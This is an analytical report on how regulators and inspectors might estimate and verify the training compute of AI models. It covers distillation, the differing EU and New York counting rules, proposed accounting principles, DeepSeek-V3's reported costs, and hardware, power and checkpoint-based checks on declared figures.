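China's Ministry of Commerce made the same point about timing in a statement that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET notes that the ministry denied the charge while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

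The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having pre-trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs. It doesn't rule out a short final stage of fine-tuning on them, since DeepSeek trained R1 from its base model in about 80 hours. It also doesn't bear on the February accusation, which concerned earlier Claude models. To settle whether K3 learned from Fable 5, investigators would need evidence from K3 itself or from Moonshot's training records.

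Account records can't reveal every teacher either. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 and run it on their own computers, and the company that made it will have no record of that use. If a developer trained the teacher itself, only that developer will have the records.

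## What can a law or an agreement conclude from an estimate?

Even if a regulator knows that a model had a teacher model, the law might not count the compute used to train the teacher. The EU, California and New York all set their thresholds in operations, but their rules count operations from different parts of a model's history.

### What the EU counts

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ applies to the cumulative computation used for training. According to Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this includes computation for work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

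In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A developer who starts from existing weights has to include the compute used to produce them. A developer who trains on private synthetic data has to include the compute used to generate it. If a model generated 100 samples and the developer kept ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. They also exempt failed experiments, research that helped only by teaching the staff something, and the training of a parent model used in distillation.

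A model can stay under the threshold because of the exemption for parent models. In the earlier example of a student with 8 billion parameters, the guidelines leave out the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher. They don't mention the teacher's computation during distillation, but the general rule seems to count it. The counted total is then 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, although the teacher and student together took 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

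For a distilled model, a forensic estimate is safer as a lower bound on lineage compute than on final-run compute. But the EU's count excludes the teacher's compute, so a lower bound on lineage compute is not necessarily a lower bound on the EU's count. A warm start causes less trouble because the EU counts the compute used for the base model.

A teacher model that its developer never sells might still fall under the Act in its own right. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether training a smaller model is such a process.

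Counting the base model's compute doesn't always make the second company responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor would exceed that threshold because it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the base model, but Nous Research would not, because it trained Meta's largest Llama 3 model only a little further.

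The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An external study for the Commission recommends using such thresholds to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

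### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as originally signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that distillation meant using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that the Act covered a distilled model only if its developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. Under such a clause, an investigator would need evidence that a small model was distilled from a covered one more than an estimate of the small model's compute.

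An amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million condition and aligned the definition with California's SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention teacher models, synthetic data or failed runs. A court could still count some of them, because the text lists what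 the count "shall include" without calling the list complete. On an ordinary reading, though, a company that distils a small model from a frontier model has not trained a frontier model.

Under the Act, a developer also counts as a "frontier developer" only if it has used that much computing power itself. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 10²⁴. The result seems to be a frontier model, but the startup does not seem to be a frontier developer. Even a perfect estimate of the model's lineage compute would not show which company has duties under the law.

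### The argument over what should count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published accounting guidelines in 2024. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), the guidelines count only end-to-end training and exclude recomputation and discarded branches.

To save memory, developers often delete some of the forward pass's intermediate results and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. This is called recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute from 6N to 8N FLOP per token, a third more, but the resulting model is the same. The Commission leaves recomputation out of the count, and there is a good case for doing so, since otherwise two companies could train identical models and report figures a third apart because one had chips with less memory.

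Leaving out discarded branches is harder to justify. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best. The Forum would count one, while Casper and colleagues would count all ten because the selection was part of how the developer got the model. They argue that under narrow rules, developers would move as much work as possible into exempt categories. The Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic text, where it counts the 90 rejected samples, but not for failed experiments.

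Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources that a developer gets for free from others. They argue that the compute behind a downloaded model is often impossible to trace, and that anyone can already use the model's capabilities. A company could publish a half-finished model just to exempt it, so they suggest counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, and would require an itemised report that auditors can check.

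Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold about tenfold for models built by reusing earlier ones, instead of changing the compute count. The regulator wouldn't have to trace a teacher model's compute, but would still have to know that there was a teacher. Outside tests can't rule one out, so the rule would depend largely on what developers disclose.

| Item | EU guidelines | New York (California similar) | Casper and colleagues |
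|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the base model | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless free and open from another developer |
| Training of a teacher | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts, with the same exemption |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data is private | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Not mentioned | Count |
| Recomputation | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |

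These rules give very different totals for the invented company from the start of the report. It used 14 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a teacher and generate text, 1 × 10²⁴ to train the released model, and 6 × 10²⁴ on trial runs and a failed version. The Forum's rule gives 1 × 10²⁴. The EU's rule adds only the compute used to generate the text. The rule proposed by Casper and colleagues gives 21 × 10²⁴, about twice the European threshold. If the company had downloaded the same teacher for free, their rule would give 7 × 10²⁴ plus the compute used to generate the text, a total that could be below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to 10²⁴, exactly the amount used to train the released model.

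A forensic examiner can do little to check the count that Casper and colleagues want, because failed runs leave no trace in the finished model. The count also exempts open resources, but a downloaded teacher model and a private one can produce the same student, so examining the student may not show which was used. Their rule makes more sense as a duty to keep records than as a way to give outsiders a figure they can verify.

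### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from, and conclude that the real cost was much greater.

DeepSeek's own reports describe a more complicated history, in which V3 and the R1 series each contributed to the other. The V3 report gives 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, and states that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. Only about 5,000 of those hours went to post-training, in which V3 learned partly from answers written by an internal model of the R1 series. The R1 that DeepSeek released was built on V3's base model, and its developers reused part of V3's fine-tuning data.

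If the internal teacher was much like the released R1, most of the compute behind it was V3's own pre-training, which the $5.576 million already includes. Adding the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, R1 and their training examples brings the total to $5.87 million. Casper and colleagues are right that the published figure omits the teacher, but on this assumption the omission is about 5%. It would be larger if the teacher started from a different base model, or if DeepSeek made many failed attempts to train it.

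The research that DeepSeek openly excludes could matter far more. By the 6ND rule, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. If earlier experiments and failed runs took twice as much compute as pre-training, including them would bring the total to about the threshold. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, total spending on research and development compute was 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of final runs. Those multiples describe dollars spent by whole companies, so they can't simply be applied to V3's compute. Still, V3 could plausibly exceed the threshold by the count that Casper and colleagues propose but not by the EU's, even if DeepSeek reported every number accurately.

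### Chips, time and power

The finished model can't provide an upper bound on training compute, but hardware records can. The Commission gives providers this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieve. (In the 6ND rule, N meant parameters.) U can't exceed 1, so N × L × H is an upper bound on the compute.

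Suppose a company says it trained a model on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. The Commission uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for this chip. The ceiling is

2,000 × (30 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 39% of peak speed, the run used 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the records are right, the run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, because even at 100% of peak speed, which no real cluster reaches, it would have used about 5.1 × 10²⁴.

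An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. At the 8-bit speed, the ceiling is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. An inspector therefore has to find out which precision was used or assume the faster speed. Hardware counts, however, include recomputation, so a figure from chip records may need to be reduced by up to a quarter to match the legal definition.

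A ceiling for one cluster also does not cover other clusters. An inspector who wants a ceiling for a company needs an inventory of all the chips it owned or rented over the whole period in which it could have trained the model. Measuring power use helps to check this inventory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 2,000 of them need about 1.4 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same efficiency would need 30,000 chips and 21 megawatts to finish in 30 days. With only 2,000 chips, it would take 15 months.

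A 2026 experiment tested whether readings like these could replace a developer's own count. The experimenter ran 88 simulated language-model training jobs on two Nvidia V100 chips, an older type, and estimated the number of operations in each from power draw, memory activity and traffic between the chips, without looking at the code. The experimenter used two thirds of the jobs to calibrate the estimate and the rest to test it. A simple formula with all three inputs had a median error of 15.1%. Power alone did better, at 12.9%, and a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%.

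The experimenter then designed jobs to fool the estimator. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. If 41% were the most that anyone could hide, a run of 10²⁵ could be estimated at only 5.9 × 10²⁴, so inspectors would have to investigate any estimate above that. Nobody knows whether that limit would hold in practice, because one person's attempts on two chips are weak evidence of what a company or state could hide on a frontier cluster with tens of thousands of newer chips. Still, the result suggests that a fifteenfold understatement would be hard to hide from someone metering the right building.

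Finding the right building is a separate problem. Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking declared training runs and checking that there are no undeclared ones. They discuss comparing hardware-based with parameter-based counts, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. They also think that companies that rent out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets. An agreement between rival states would demand more, because inspectors would have to measure the operations themselves without access to the code, data or weights. The two-chip experiment was a first attempt at such a measurement, but it can't show which model the operations went into.

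### An estimate fifteen times the declared figure

Suppose a company declares 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, a fifth of the European threshold. An examiner uses a benchmark curve to estimate 3 × 10²⁵, three times the threshold. The Commission allows providers a 30% margin, far too small to explain the gap.

Ordinary error in the estimate might explain some of the gap between it and the declared figure. With an error factor of 3, the estimate's range starts at 10²⁵, which is the threshold. With a factor of 10, it starts at 3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold but still above the declared figure. The error factor would have to be at least 15 for the range to include the declared figure.

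The other explanations are about what the company did.

| Possible explanation | Is the declaration right under EU rules? | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's training methods are much better than those behind the examiner's curve | Yes | A small supervised run with the same methods |
| The model learned from a teacher | Yes, if the company counted the private text it generated | Training data, account records and comparisons with possible teachers |
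| Reasoning training, or practice on similar questions, raised the scores | Yes, if the company counted that training | New test questions, and scores from before post-training |
| The company started from existing weights and left out their compute | No | Early saved copies of the model, and comparisons with other models' weights |
| The company left out a training stage or a second cluster | No | Chip inventories, rental contracts, power records and staff testimony |
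| The company understated the number of training tokens | No | Training logs, and a rerun of selected steps |

The gap could have an ordinary, innocent explanation. If using a teacher model cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 and better methods cut it by a factor of 5, together they account for the whole gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a factor of 5 is a little over eight months of progress.

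A company could also make a false declaration by honest mistake. If it built on an open model it had downloaded, it might reasonably think, as Casper and colleagues do, that the compute another developer used to train that model should not count. The EU's guidelines do count it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the cumulative total for any model built on it is over the threshold, however little compute the company added.

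An inspector who gets the weights can use the number of active parameters to judge whether the declared or the estimated compute is more plausible. If the model has 20 billion active parameters, the declared 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion training tokens, which is ordinary. The estimated 3 × 10²⁵ would require 250 trillion, which is possible, but a teacher model or better methods would explain the high scores more naturally. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, the declaration implies only 1.7 trillion tokens, about 8 per parameter, which is very little for a model that performs so well. The estimate implies 25 trillion, or 125 per parameter, which is normal. In that case, the inspector should look for an undeclared base model or a missing part of the run.

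Inspectors can then use saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to help tell a warm start from a long hidden run. If training began from random weights, the first checkpoint should predict text no better than chance. Inspectors can also pick several later checkpoints at random, rerun the training steps that follow each one, and check whether they get nearly the same weights as the company did. A false history that passes this test would probably take a lot of computation to produce. The test is less useful for detecting a teacher model, because training on generated text looks the same as training on any other text unless inspectors examine the data.

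In the EU, the estimate alone would not justify a fine, but it could justify a request for information. The Commission can also evaluate the model and, since 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can classify a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, even when its compute is below 10²⁵ operations. The benchmark scores bear directly on that decision, so the Commission may not need to convert them into an uncertain estimate of compute. New York's law offers no such alternative because it defines a frontier model by compute alone.

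If the company explains the gap by admitting that it used a teacher, it has complied with the EU's count. Under the rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, the same admission would lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the law would then cover the model, which used 2 × 10²⁴. States agreeing on an international cap on training would have to decide beforehand whether to limit the operations each party performs or the capability of the resulting models. A party that distils someone else's model could stay within a limit on operations and still end up with a model as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

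### An estimate below the declared figure

Suppose a company declares 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold, and the examiner's estimate is 3 × 10²⁴. The lower estimate doesn't confirm the declaration, because it may capture only a small part of the training compute. Llama 3 8B took about 2 to 8 times the least compute that would give the same predicted loss, depending on the constants used in the prediction. If this company overtrained its model to the same extent, the true figure lies between 6 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the declaration could be correct or the model could be well over the threshold.

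The company could also have trained the model to do badly on the examiner's questions. Even a very accurate benchmark curve would not help, because a lower bound of 3 × 10²⁴ is consistent with any larger number.

To confirm that the company stayed below 10²⁵ operations, inspectors need an upper bound calculated from chips, time and power. If the only cluster available to the company could have performed at most 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the period, the model is below the threshold regardless of its scores. If the cluster could have performed 5 × 10²⁵, the inspectors have to find out how much of the period it spent training the model.

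Under an agreement that tracks chips, a party might have a reason to overstate a model's training compute. Suppose it declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a permitted model that took 3 × 10²⁴. It could have used the other 6 × 10²⁴ to train a secret model, and the total would still match the power records. An estimate well below the declared figure would therefore be a reason to look more closely, although ordinary overtraining would produce the same gap. Rerunning steps from the declared model's checkpoints could show whether its training used all the compute declared for it.
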